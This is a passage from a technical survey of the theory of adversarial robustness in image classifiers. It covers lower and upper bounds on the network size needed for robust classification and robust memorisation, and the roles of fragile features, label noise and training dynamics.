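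They attribute the difference to how the models handle small signals. The attack changes very many hidden entries by a tiny amount each, and a ReLU unit with a suitable threshold outputs zero for such amounts, while the simpler models add them all up. This is a form of rounding, and it is possible because the data still have a gap between zero and the non-zero hidden entries, which all have a size of at least 1/√k. The right class was not enough by itself, since the same network had almost no robust accuracy after ordinary training, even with unlimited data.

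### One fragile coordinate and a hard function

Nakkiran's answer to the rounding objection is Construction 2, in which no cheap preprocessing helps. Let z be a string of n random bits, and let g be a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every such string. The label is y = g(z), and the input is

x = (ε·g(z), z₁, …, zₙ).

The first coordinate is ε when the label is 1 and 0 otherwise, so a classifier that reads only this coordinate has standard error 0. But an adversary with radius ε can set it to 0 on every input, leaving only the bits of z, so a robust classifier has to compute g. Nakkiran calls the first coordinate an "easy but fragile" feature.

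The proof turns any robust classifier into a program for g. Given a string z, the program puts a 0 in front of it and runs the classifier on the result. The input (0, z) is in the perturbation set of the true input whether g(z) is 0 or 1, so the output equals g(z) whenever the classifier is right under attack. The program's error rate on random strings is therefore at most the classifier's robust error, and the program takes only slightly longer to run than the classifier. A function g is average-case hard if no program within some time limit does noticeably better than guessing on random strings. For such a g, every classifier within roughly that limit has a robust error close to 1/2.

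A robust classifier exists when ε is below 1/2. It ignores the first coordinate, rounds the others to 0 or 1, and computes g. Nakkiran allows any ε below 1, but when ε is 1/2 or more, the adversary can move every bit to 1/2 and make all inputs identical.

Nakkiran describes g as hard for all programs that run in time 2^O(n), which covers 2^(Cn) for every constant C. No function is that hard, because a lookup table with 2ⁿ entries computes any g, and a program can scan the whole table in time of order n·2ⁿ, well below 2^(2n). His definition allows a separate program for each n, so the table may be part of the program. Average-case hardness can therefore hold only up to time 2^(cn) for some small constant c.

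Functions this hard are common. Suppose n = 100 and we pick g at random from all functions on 100 bits. The probability that a given program agrees with g on more than 51% of strings is at most exp(−2 × 0.01² × 2¹⁰⁰), or about exp(−2.5 × 10²⁶). There are only about exp(7 × 10²⁵) programs of up to 10²⁶ bits, so almost certainly none of them agrees with g on more than 51% of strings, no matter how long it runs. A classifier with a robust error below 49% therefore takes more than about 10²⁶ bits to write down, while the accurate classifier reads a single number.

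The exponential gap is in the length and running time of one classifier, not in the richness of a class, since a class that contains only the robust classifier has VC dimension 0. Construction 2 also differs from the cryptographic results of Bubeck and colleagues, where the obstacle is learning a robust classifier.

Nakkiran's formal version is meant to hide the fragile feature, so that no coordinate stands out. It replaces the first coordinate with n pairs of numbers, each made up of a random number a between 0 and 1 and the number a + 2ε·g(z), which wraps around to 0 when it passes 1. The proof works only if the adversary's changes wrap around too, and his definition of robust error does not allow this. Without wrapping, there is an easy robust classifier for the radii he considers, which are below 1/8. It checks whether the two numbers in some pair differ by more than 1/2. If the label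 is 1, some pair very probably wraps around, and its numbers still differ by at least 1 − 4ε after the attack, which is more than 1/2. If the label is 0, the numbers in every pair start out equal, and the adversary can separate them by at most 2ε, which is less than 1/4. The simple version does not have this problem.

The other objection is that g is artificial. Nakkiran accepts that a function this hard is unlikely to occur in nature, but replies that g need only be hard for the classifiers under consideration, such as neural networks of a certain size. This makes the example more realistic but weakens the conclusion, because a somewhat larger network might then be robust.

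Applying the argument to images requires evidence that ordinary networks use fragile features and that networks of the current size cannot recognize images robustly. The experiment of Tsipras and colleagues with handwritten 5s and 7s supports the first claim, at least for linear classifiers. The construction cannot show whether the second is true, so that claim has to be tested empirically.

### A different representation of the same points

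Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) argue in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that robustness can depend on how a class represents its inputs, and that a robust class need not be richer in the statistical sense. In their example, the inputs lie in small discs in the plane. Discs centred at (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on have one label, and those centred at (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 3) and so on have the other.

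A straight line can run diagonally between the two rows of discs. Its distance from the nearest centres is 1/(2√2), or about 0.354, so it separates the labels whenever the discs' radius is smaller than that. A parity classifier instead rounds both coordinates to the nearest integer and checks whether their sum is even or odd. Its boundary looks like a staircase along the rows and comes no closer than 0.5 to any centre.

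With discs of radius 0.346, the line passes within 0.008 of the data, while the staircase stays at least 0.154 away. Sanyal and colleagues prove that at any perturbation radius above 0.02, every linear classifier with no standard error has a robust error above 0.05%, while the parity classifier has no robust error up to a radius of 0.145. The linear classifiers' actual robust error is larger than this negligible lower bound. For the line midway between the rows, it is about 0.4% at radius 0.02 and 14% at radius 0.145.

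The class that contains only the parity rule and its opposite has VC dimension 1, while linear classifiers in the plane have VC dimension 3, even though the staircase looks more complicated than the line. This is because a designer who offers the learner only those two functions has already built in almost the whole answer, including the position of the grid.

Sanyal and colleagues tested whether a better representation also improves robustness on images. CIFAR-100 has 100 detailed categories grouped into 20 broad ones. They trained a network on the detailed labels, added up its scores within each broad category, and compared it with a network trained on the broad labels. The network trained on detailed labels had lower robust error at every perturbation size. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues report the same comparison for Restricted ImageNet in *Choice of Representation Matters for Adversarial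 Robustness*.

These networks had ordinary training. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) reports the opposite effect with robust training. On a two-way task, networks trained with fewer output categories were clearly more robust than those trained with more. Detailed labels may thus improve the features that ordinary training finds but make robust training harder, so their benefit does not carry over to the networks people would use as defences.

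### Fitting mislabelled examples

Representation also matters when some training labels are wrong. Large networks can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still be accurate on new inputs, which researchers call benign overfitting. Sanyal and colleagues show that benign overfitting can destroy robustness. If a classifier reproduces a wrong label at a training point, an adversary can fool it on any nearby input by moving that input to the training point.

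Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over ten intervals of width 1/2 on the number line, and 5% of the training labels are wrong at random. The intervals can be divided into 100 pieces of length 0.05. With 20,000 training examples, each piece contains ten mislabelled examples on average, and the chance that any piece has none is below 1%. A classifier that fits all the labels then almost certainly has a robust error of 100% at a radius of 0.05. Its standard error can still be 0, because it may be wrong only at the mislabelled points themselves, and the probability that a new input lands exactly on one is zero.

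Sanyal and colleagues compare two hypothesis classes on inputs that lie within 1/4 of certain integers. The correct label depends on whether a hidden selection of the integer's binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. Classifiers in the first class round the input and apply a parity rule of this kind. The second class consists of all unions of intervals.

A parity rule gives the same label to every point around an integer, so it cannot fit the noisy labels. With enough data, the parity rule that makes the fewest training mistakes is the correct one. Its standard error is 0, and its robust error is also 0 at any perturbation radius below 1/4. Unions of intervals can fit every training label and still have a standard error of 0. But at any perturbation radius, once the sample is large enough, every union that fits all the training labels has a robust error of at least 10%.

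The class of unions also contains the robust classifier, because the correct rule is a union of intervals. The lowest robust error in both classes is therefore 0, so hypothesis (C) does not explain the difference. The larger class fails because the learner uses it to fit the noise. A learner that tolerated some training errors could find the robust classifier in either class.

Adversarial training seems to leave some label noise unfitted. When Sanyal and colleagues randomised the labels of 15% of MNIST, ordinary training fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had randomised labels. But if they used the standard 60,000 training images, about 8,100 labels were wrong, so this network still fitted most of the noise.

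Mislabelled examples explain fragility less completely for real images than for points on a line. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, extend the result to all distributions on a bounded region, but the required sample grows with the number of small balls needed to cover the data. For MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, they estimate that it could exceed 10⁷⁸⁴ images. They also prove that no bound that holds for all classifiers can be much better. For points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, some classifier fits exponentially many noisy labels and remains robust. Yet label noise makes real networks fragile with only 50,000 images, so part of the cause must be that the hypothesis class or the training method favours fragile fits.

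The kind of label noise also affects robustness. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabelled about 9% of the images, a network that fitted all the labels was almost as robust as one trained on the correct labels. Random errors at the same rate reduced robustness more. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that people mostly mislabel unusual images, which have few others near them.

In linear regression with more parameters than examples, a common choice is the exact fit with the smallest weights. Hao and Zhang (2024) prove in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that when this model overfits benignly, it is always vulnerable, even if the true function is robust.

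Paleka and Sanyal also construct two hypothesis classes that can fit the same noisy data exactly but differ in how robust those fits can be. The inputs lie on a line in the plane. Classifiers in the first class can change their label in a tiny interval around each mislabelled point, so some exact fit is fragile only near those points. Classifiers in the second class can change their label only in T-shaped regions. The thin stem of each T touches the line at a mislabelled point, and the wide bar lies just above the line, where no natural input falls. The adversary can push any input below the bar up into it, so a handful of mislabelled examples is enough to make every exact fit in this class fragile over a large part of the line.

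## Linearly separable data that need very large networks to be classified robustly

Nakkiran's Construction 2 pairs an easy but fragile coordinate with a function that is hard to compute. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, use a similar pairing to show that robustness can take far more parameters than accuracy. They construct two sets of points that a hyperplane separates perfectly. The sets are far enough apart that assigning each input to the nearer set is robust, but no ReLU network of moderate size can classify them robustly.

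Let the inputs lie in the unit cube in d dimensions, let s be the separation in the ℓ∞ norm, and fix any robustness ratio below 1. According to the theorem, there are two linearly separable sets with separation at least s on which every ReLU network with up to the order of

(1/s)^((d−1)/6)

parameters has a robust error above a fixed positive constant. The proof gives a constant of 10% if all points are equally likely. If the rarest point has only half the probability it would have under an even distribution, the guaranteed error falls to 5%. A similar theorem holds for Euclidean perturbations.

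Without an adversary, the same data are easy to classify. A hyperplane has d + 1 parameters, and an efficient algorithm can learn one with standard error at most β using on the order of d/β² examples. Li and colleagues assume linear separability for this reason. They also prove that if the sets are merely well separated, even a standard error of 0 can require exponentially many parameters, whereas in practice networks of ordinary size classify images accurately.

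### Ten billion points and one hyperplane

Suppose the data have d = 11 coordinates and separation s = 0.1, so half the separation is 0.05. Each of the first ten coordinates has one of K = 10 values (0.1, 0.2, ..., 1), which gives 10¹⁰ positions. In general, K is 1/s rounded down, and there are K^(d−1) positions. A labelling φ assigns +1 or −1 to each position, in any pattern. Each position holds one point, whose eleventh coordinate is 0.51 if its label is +1 and 0.49 if it is −1.

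The hyperplane x₁₁ = 0.5 separates the labels. Any two points differ by at least 0.1 in one of the first ten coordinates, so the separation is at least 0.1. With a perturbation radius of 0.025, the robustness ratio is at most 0.5. However, the adversary can push every point across the hyperplane, so the hyperplane has a robust error of 1.

The attack works because each point is 0.01 from the hyperplane, less than the perturbation radius. The hyperplane, which has twelve parameters, would be robust at any radius below 0.01. The theorem still holds for arbitrarily small radii because Li and colleagues fix the radius first and then place the points within that distance of the hyperplane. The theorem does not apply to data that a hyperplane separates with a margin wider than the radius.

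### From robustness to memorisation

The adversary can set the eleventh coordinate of any point to exactly 0.5. A robust classifier has to label the resulting point correctly using only its other coordinates. The 10¹⁰ points produced this way are the same for every φ and only their correct labels differ, so a robust classifier has to store φ almost completely.

Suppose that for every φ, some network with at most M parameters has a robust error of at most 10%. These networks may have different architectures, but the standard bounds on VC dimension apply to a single architecture. Li and colleagues therefore embed them all in one "enveloping" network with M − 1 hidden layers of M units each and at most M³ parameters. With the right weights, it computes the same function as any of the smaller networks.

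If no errors were allowed, the enveloping network could produce every labelling of the 10¹⁰ points, so its VC dimension would be at least 10¹⁰. But each network may be wrong on 10% of the points, and those points may differ between labellings. The proof accounts for these errors by counting the same objects in two ways.

Let n = 10¹⁰, and consider sets of n/2 positions together with their labels. For each φ, some network is right on at least 0.9n positions, which contain C(0.9n, n/2) sets of this size, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Any one labelled set fits at most 2^(n/2) different φ, because φ is free only on the other n/2 positions. Since there are 2ⁿ labellings in total, the enveloping network correctly classifies at least 2^(n/2) · C(0.9n, n/2) distinct labelled sets. There are only C(n, n/2) ways to choose the positions, so on some set of n/2 positions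 it produces at least

2^(n/2) · C(0.9n, n/2) / C(n, n/2) ≥ 1.6^(n/2)

different labellings.

A class with VC dimension v can label m points in at most (em/v)^v ways when m is larger than v. For m = n/2 and v = m/10, this is about 1.39^m, which is less than 1.6^m. The VC dimension of the enveloping network must therefore exceed n/20, or 500 million. The parameter count here is M³, and the VC dimension of a ReLU network grows at most roughly with the square of its parameter count. So M⁶ must be at least of order K^(d−1), which means M must be at least of order K^((d−1)/6).

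For d = 11 and K = 10, the formula gives 10^(10/6), or about 46 parameters, times an unspecified constant. The bound is this weak mainly because the enveloping network is much larger than the networks it contains. There are only about M^(2M) ways to connect a network with M parameters, so we can count the labellings of each architecture separately, which raises the exponent to about (d − 1)/2. For the same d and K, the bound is then on the order of 10⁵ parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the number of layers is fixed, the exponent rises to about d − 1, which is nearly one parameter per position.

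In high dimensions, even the original exponent gives enormous numbers. For the dimension and measured separation of CIFAR-10, K is 4 and the formula gives about 10³⁰⁸. Therefore, no network that could be built would robustly classify some dataset with that dimension and separation. The theorem does not imply that CIFAR-10 is such a dataset.

### Some labelling is hard, but which?

In the theorem, the dimension and separation determine a network size, and for some labelling of the data, no network up to that size can classify robustly. The theorem does not show this for every labelling, and because the proof is by contradiction, it does not construct a hard one.

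However, a random labelling is almost certain to be hard. In the example, a class with VC dimension of at most 500 million can label the n positions in at most about 2^(0.29n) ways. Each of these differs on at most 10% of the positions from at most 2^(0.47n) labellings, so the class can come that close to at most 2^(0.76n) of the 2ⁿ possible labellings. The chance that a random φ is among them is below 1 in 2^(2,000,000,000).

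Labellings with a pattern can be classified robustly by small networks. If φ is +1 when the first coordinate is above 0.55 and −1 otherwise, the hyperplane x₁ = 0.55 is robust at any radius below 0.05. A network with fewer than 1,000 parameters can classify a checkerboard, in which neighbouring positions along every axis have opposite labels, with a robust error of 0 at radius 0.025. It rounds each of the ten coordinates with 18 ReLU units, adds up the results in one unit, and uses 90 more to determine whether the sum is even or odd. The checkerboard's boundary is about as convoluted as the grid permits, so a complicated boundary does not by itself require a large network. The random labelling needs a large network because no rule shorter than a list of the labels describes it.

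Natural labels are probably more like the checkerboard than the random list. In the random grid, an interior position has 59,048 neighbours at distance 0.1, and their labels give no information about the label of that position. If images were like this, a learner using robust features could do no better than guessing on new images. Yet the most robust CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues did far better than guessing on test images under attack.

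The random grid also takes too much data to learn. A million training examples cover at most 0.01% of the positions. At the remaining positions, the adversary removes the only information about the label, so any learner has a robust error of about 50%, whatever its hypothesis class. Nakkiran's hypotheses (A) and (C) are therefore both true of this task, and the theorem is not evidence for one over the other. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise proves that some robust tasks require a number of examples exponential in the dimension.

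### Other model families

The argument uses only one property of ReLU networks, that their VC dimension is at most a polynomial in the number of parameters. Li and colleagues extend it to every family with this property, including networks with sigmoid or piecewise polynomial units, so replacing one common type of network with another will not avoid the bound. The condition excludes families such as the sign of sin(θx). The argument also covers networks whose weights are real numbers of unlimited precision, unlike Nakkiran's argument for random functions, which relies on counting the bits in a program.

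Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, state an exponential bound on network size for data that some polynomial-size network classifies accurately but not robustly. They present this as a generalisation of the linearly separable case, but they too claim only that a hard distribution exists, and the linearly separable grid is already an example.

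### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Images may occupy only a small part of the space of all pixel values. Li and colleagues cite work that compresses the 784 pixels of MNIST digits to about 10 numbers. They ask whether networks can be smaller when the data lie on a manifold, a curved surface with k dimensions inside the d-dimensional cube.

Without such structure, their upper bound on the size of a robust network is of order ((1 − c)s/2)^(−d), up to logarithmic factors, where c is the robustness ratio. They derive it by approximating the score of the distance-based classifier, scaled to run from −1 to 1. A network that stays within 1 − c of this score everywhere is robust at ratio c. Since the scaled score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/s, a network can interpolate it from a fine enough grid, but the number of grid points is exponential in d.

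On a manifold, the grid only has to cover the surface. The proof divides it into small patches and projects each patch onto a space of roughly k log d dimensions, which nearly preserves distances. It then approximates the score there and joins the pieces smoothly. The resulting bound is of order

((1 − c)s / (2√d))^(−k̃), where k̃ is of order k log d.

The abstract gives this bound as exp(O(k)), but √d and log d make it grow faster than any polynomial in d even when k is fixed. For MNIST's measured separation of 0.737 and a radius of 0.1, it comes to about 10¹³⁴ parameters if every unknown constant is 1. The bound without the manifold assumption is about 10⁴⁴⁷. Neither is a realistic estimate of the network size needed. The manifold theorem also covers only perturbations that stay on the manifold, but an attacker who can change every pixel may leave it.

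The lower bound for manifolds is of order (s√(d/k))^(−k/2). Its proof places many well-separated points on the manifold and gives them arbitrary labels, as the grid construction does, but here no hyperplane separates the classes. The proof therefore doesn't use the adversary, and the bound also holds for standard error. This means it does not show that robustness requires a larger network than accuracy on a manifold. The bound is also trivial for MNIST, where s√(d/k) is about 6.5 and the formula gives a value below 1.

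### Structure that allows small networks

Li and colleagues leave open which assumptions on the data would permit robust networks of polynomial size. One candidate is that the robust score is a composition of simple parts. *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) restates a theorem by Poggio and colleagues about functions that combine their inputs in a hierarchy, with each part depending on at most q variables. If such a function has Lipschitz constant L, a ReLU network with the same hierarchy can approximate it to within an error η using on the order of

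(d − 1)(L/η)^q

neurons. The dimension is no longer in the exponent.

We can apply the theorem to a robust score if the error bound holds at every input, although the theorem is not about robustness. With the separation and usual radius for CIFAR-10, L is about 9.4 and the score can be off by up to 0.71. If each part of the score depended on only two variables, about 540,000 neurons would suffice, ignoring constant factors. The general upper bound for the same L and error is around 10³⁴⁵¹ neurons. Nobody has shown that a robust score for images has the two-variable hierarchical form, and the distance-based score doesn't obviously have it.

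*Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) proves a sharper result for the case where the parts are smooth and the inputs lie on a low-dimensional set. The network only has to be slightly larger than one that approximates the hardest single part. But the guarantee covers only inputs on the set, and a robust classifier would also need it to hold for perturbed inputs around the set.

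*Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu, 2024) studies targets that depend on only a few directions in the input space, for Euclidean perturbations and squared error. If the coordinates along these directions are independent of the rest, a learner can find the directions by ordinary training and then robustly tune only the last layer. The number of additional examples this takes does not depend on d. In the random grid, by contrast, the robust label depends on all of the first d − 1 coordinates.

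*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) models inputs as collections of patches, like small regions of a photograph. A few patches contain a strong feature of the class, such as a cat's ears, and many contain a weak one, such as the texture of its fur. The adversary can overwrite the weak features but barely affects the strong ones. A two-layer convolutional network with one filter per class, matched to that class's strong feature, is accurate and robust. With d numbers per patch and k classes, it has only kd weights.

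### Expressive power or training

Li and colleagues conjecture that networks do poorly on new images under attack because of their limited expressive power, not because of flaws in the training algorithms. Yang and colleagues concluded the opposite because image classes are separated, but the grid's classes are separated too and can still require a very large network. The theorem doesn't establish the conjecture either, because it shows only that artificial labels can be hard, and the conjecture depends on natural labels being hard.

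Human vision is evidence against the extreme version of the conjecture. If people recognise images robustly, a classifier the size of a brain is enough, so robust recognition cannot require anything like 10³⁰⁸ parameters. Networks could still be too small by a factor of ten or a thousand, but an exponential lower bound is not evidence for that.

Several theorems show that training can fail to find a robust network even when the hypothesis class contains one. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks, with robustness measured on the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves it for data in clusters whose centres are nearly uncorrelated. On such data, gradient descent with infinitely small steps is biased towards two-layer networks that are accurate on new inputs but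 easy to attack, even when the networks have far more parameters than necessary.

The patch model shows how this happens. Early in training, each feature's weight grows at a rate that depends on the sum of the cubes of its strengths across patches. In one of Li and Li's simulations, one patch has a strong feature of size 2 and fifteen have a weak feature of size 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. The weak feature's weight therefore grows faster, and the network uses that feature to fit the training data, which leaves almost no error from which to learn the strong one. Under adversarial training, the weak feature's weight stops growing once the attack can cancel the feature, and the strong feature's weight overtakes it. Li and Li prove that the same network then becomes robust.

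Adversarial training can also fail when the hypothesis class contains a very small robust classifier, in which case a lack of expressive power cannot explain the failure. In the model from *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, one patch of each input contains a signal whose direction gives the label, and the other patches contain noise. The adversary can only weaken or strengthen the signal, so a single linear filter aligned with the signal classifies correctly under any such attack smaller than the signal. But when the attack radius is just below the signal's strength, the attack can remove almost all of the signal. The network learns enough of the signal to classify unaltered inputs, then fits the attacked training examples by memorising their noise. Its robust error on new inputs is at least about 1/2.

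The simulations in these two papers are weaker evidence than the theorems. In the noise model's simulation, the radius equals the signal's strength, so the adversary can erase the signal and no classifier can have a robust error below 1/2. In the other paper's simulation, examples with different labels are only about 2 apart and the radius is 1.2, so the robustness ratio is above 1 and the measured robust accuracy can only reflect the particular attack used.

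The theorems cover only two-layer networks and artificial data. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), most theory of adversarial training covers only linear models or "lazy" networks, whose weights barely move from their starting values. Wang and colleagues proved in 2022 that lazy networks remain vulnerable, so the easiest theory to develop doesn't cover the kind of training that might produce a robust network.

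## How many parameters it takes to fit a training set robustly

The exponential lower bound of Li and colleagues concerns inputs the learner has never seen. Fitting a finite training set robustly is much easier. They cite robust training methods that reach nearly 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, although all existing methods leave a large robust error on new images. They also prove that about Nd non-zero weights, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to fit any N training examples in d dimensions at a robustness ratio below 1/2.

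A network *robustly memorises* a training set if it gives every point within distance ε of a training example the label of that example:

f(z) = yᵢ whenever ‖z − xᵢ‖ < ε, for i = 1, …, N.

*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) bounds the number of parameters needed to robustly fit the hardest dataset of N examples, mainly for Euclidean distance. The bounds depend on the radius and the separation only through the robustness ratio, ρ, because rescaling the data doesn't change the number of parameters needed. Doubling every coordinate doubles the separation, and so doubles the radius at a given ratio. Halving the network's first-layer weights then lets it fit the enlarged data at the same ratio.

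### Fitting the examples without an adversary

Ordinary memorisation is the case ρ = 0. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) shows that on the order of N parameters are enough. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) reduces this to about √N + d, up to logarithmic factors, for bounded data in which no two examples are too close together.

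Their network first projects every example onto a line. It divides the line into about √N intervals with about √N examples each. For each interval, it stores two very long integers, one listing the positions of the examples and the other their labels. Given an input, the network finds the input's interval, checks the listed positions one by one until one matches, and outputs the corresponding label. It is 12 units wide and about √N layers deep.

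No construction can do much better, because a network with P parameters has a VC dimension of at most order P², so fitting every labelling of N points takes at least on the order of √N parameters. Networks can use fewer than N parameters by storing more bits in each weight. N arbitrary binary labels contain N bits of information, so √N weights must hold about √N bits each. For 50,000 examples, that is more than 200 bits per weight, while standard number formats have 16 or 32. Vardi and colleagues prove that networks with fewer bits per weight need correspondingly more weights.

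This way of fitting the data is fragile. The proof guarantees only that, after the projection onto a line, the gaps between examples are at least on the order of 1/(N²√d) times the original distances. A small perturbation of an example can therefore make the network output the wrong label.

### Why the first layer has to be wide

Kim and colleagues use a simple dataset to show that a robust network may need a wide first layer. The d unit vectors (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on have one label, and the origin has the other. The separation between the classes is 1, so at robustness ratio ρ the adversary can move each point by up to ρ/2.

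Suppose the first layer has m units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, so the layer's output depends only on the projection of the input onto an m-dimensional subspace. If two inputs have the same projection, the network gives them the same label.

The squared lengths of the d projected unit vectors add up to at most m. Their average is therefore at most m/d, and at least one unit vector has a projection within √(m/d) of the origin. Projection does not shrink the radius of the balls around the examples, which is still ρ/2. The ball around this projected vector must not overlap the ball around the origin, so their centres must be at least ρ apart. It follows that √(m/d) ≥ ρ, or

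m ≥ ρ²d.

An ordinary classifier for these points needs only one unit, which checks whether the coordinates add up to more than 1/2. For d = 100, that boundary is 0.05 from every point, so the classifier is robust up to a ratio of 0.1. Robustness at a ratio of 0.5 takes at least 25 units. For this dataset, 25 units that each add up four coordinates are enough at any ratio below 0.5 if the later layers are large enough.

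If the number of examples N is less than d + 1, the same argument with N − 1 unit vectors shows that the width must be at least ρ²(N − 1). If N is greater than d + 1, Kim and colleagues place the extra points far away, and the bound is still ρ²d. Vardi and colleagues' network has a single unit in its first layer, so it cannot robustly memorise the unit-vector dataset at a ratio ρ above 1/√d.

Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, study the widest layer instead of the first. For any width k below d, they prove that some dataset defeats every network of that width, however deep, if

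ρ > 4832 · N^(−2/k).

At a fixed ratio, the width must therefore grow at least as fast as log N. The constant makes this bound weak in practice, since it rules out a width of 12 only when there are more than 10²² examples. Egosi and colleagues also prove that a width of order log N is enough for ratios up to order 1/√d. At larger ratios, the bound from the unit vectors is stronger, and Kim and colleagues show that a width of about ρ²d is enough, up to logarithmic factors.

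Li and colleagues' construction is much wider, with about Nd units in a layer. They suggest that this width, if it cannot be reduced, may explain why wider networks are easier to train robustly. But Egosi and colleagues' construction needs only d + 6 units per layer for any ratio below 1, in a network with about Nd layers, so the explanation fails in that form.

### Lower bounds on the number of parameters

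The number of parameters that Kim and colleagues prove necessary is of order

(ρ² min(N, d) + 1)d + min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d) · √N.

The first term comes from the width bound, since each first-layer unit has d weights. This count includes weights that are zero. In the example with 25 units and 100 coordinates, only 100 of the 2,500 first-layer weights are non-zero. The first term disappears if we count only non-zero weights, as in Li and colleagues' results.

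The second term comes from the VC dimension. Suppose each of k standard unit vectors has a label, + or −, in any pattern. One training example, labelled +, is at the point whose k coordinates are these signs (+1 or −1), and another, labelled −, is at the opposite point. The two examples are 2√k apart, so the adversary's radius is ρ√k. Each unit vector is at distance √(k − 1) from the example with the same label. If ρ is at least √(1 − 1/k), each unit vector lies inside that example's ball or on its edge, so a network that robustly fits the two examples also labels all k unit vectors correctly.

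A class that can robustly fit any two examples can produce all 2ᵏ labellings of k points. With N/2 such pairs placed far apart, its VC dimension is at least kN/2, so P² must be at least of order kN. The largest possible k is about 1/(1 − ρ²), capped at d.

At the maximum ratio, the lower bound is √(Nd) parameters. Li and colleagues had stated this bound without specifying a range of ratios, and Kim and colleagues show that it holds for ratios of at least √(1 − 1/d), which is about 0.995 for d = 100. It cannot hold at every ratio, because about √N + d parameters are enough when the ratio is very small.

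### Constructions for small, medium and large ratios

For ratios up to 1/(5N√d), Kim and colleagues need only about √N + d parameters, as in ordinary memorisation. They project the data onto about log N dimensions, which roughly preserves the relative distances between examples, and lay a grid over the result, with cells small enough that examples with different labels never share one. If each cell has side 1, an example rules out at most 2/(3N) of the possible shifts of the grid in each coordinate, so some shift leaves every example at least 1/(3N) from every grid line. Each ball then fits inside one cell. The network numbers the cells and uses the method of Vardi and colleagues to look up each cell's label.

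When ρ is between 1/(5N√d) and 1/(5√d), the balls are too large for one shift to keep them all inside their cells. Kim and colleagues divide the examples into groups and use a different shift for each, which takes about N·d^(1/4)·√ρ parameters, plus d for the input. But the output of a ReLU network cannot jump at a cell boundary, so thin bands of wrong labels remain, and some may cross the balls. These bands can be made to fill an arbitrarily small share of each ball, but that does not guarantee a robust fit, because an adversary needs only one wrong point. Adding units whose output can jump removes the errors without changing the order of the parameter count. Egosi and colleagues' construction gives a perfect fit with ReLU units alone, using about N + d parameters by Kim and colleagues' calculation.

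For larger ratios, Kim and colleagues start from a 2024 construction by Yu, Gao and Zhang that is about d units wide and N layers deep. It works at any ratio below 1 and takes about Nd² parameters. They first project the data onto about ρ²d dimensions, which keeps balls with different labels apart and lowers the parameter count to about Nd²ρ⁴.

The table gives the bounds for N = 10,000 and d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

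| Robustness ratio | Lower bound | Earlier upper bound | Kim and colleagues' upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 200 | 10,100 | 200 |
| 0.02 | 204 | 10,100 | 4,600, with some errors inside the balls |
| 0.5 | 2,700 | 100 million | 6 million |

At the smallest ratio, the upper and lower bounds match, and robustness requires no extra parameters. At a ratio of 0.5, robust memorisation needs at least thirteen times as many parameters as ordinary memorisation, but the upper bound is more than 2,000 times the lower one, and the true number could be anywhere between them.

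The proven increase in parameters at a ratio of 0.5 depends on counting weights that are zero. If only non-zero weights are counted, the upper bound falls to 250,000 and the lower bound to about 115, which is no more than ordinary memorisation may need. Under this count, the lower bound rises substantially only as the ratio approaches 1, where it reaches √(Nd), or 1,000.

These formulas describe how the number of parameters grows, not realistic network sizes. The construction for small ratios projects the data onto about 864 ln N dimensions, which is nearly 8,000 for 10,000 examples. The data have only 100 dimensions, so the projection doesn't reduce the dimension. It doesn't for CIFAR-10 either, where the formula gives about 9,300 dimensions and the images have 3,072. At a ratio of 0.5, the network would also have on the order of 10,000 layers, and each weight could need on the order of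 10,000 bits.

The match at small ratios is also between the hardest dataset for ordinary memorisation and the hardest one for robust memorisation. On a single dataset, the difference can be much larger. A hyperplane with twelve parameters separates Li and colleagues' grid of ten billion points, but fitting the grid's arbitrary labels robustly takes on the order of √(10¹⁰), or 100,000, parameters, however small the ratio.

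### Where image datasets fall

The ratios from Yang and colleagues' measurements range from 0.06 for Restricted ImageNet to 0.66 for SVHN, but they use the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is a cube whose corners are a Euclidean distance of ε√d from its centre, or about 1.7 for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031. The Euclidean constructions would cover these cubes directly only if images with different labels were more than 3.4 apart in Euclidean distance, and the ℓ∞ measurements show only that they are at least 0.212 apart.

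Kim and colleagues' general conversion to the ℓ∞ norm therefore divides all the thresholds by √d. For CIFAR-10, robustness requires no extra parameters up to a ratio of 1/(5Nd), or about 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to changes millions of times smaller than one step in an 8-bit pixel value. The range for large ratios runs from 1/(5d), or 0.000065, to 1/√d, or 0.018. Beyond that, the converted constructions give no guarantee.

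CIFAR-10's ratio of 0.29 and those of the other three datasets are well above that limit, so these image benchmarks are far outside the range where robustness needs no extra parameters. Li and colleagues' construction still covers CIFAR-10, because it works directly in the ℓ∞ norm for ratios below 1/2. For CIFAR-10, the construction takes about 150 million non-zero weights, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

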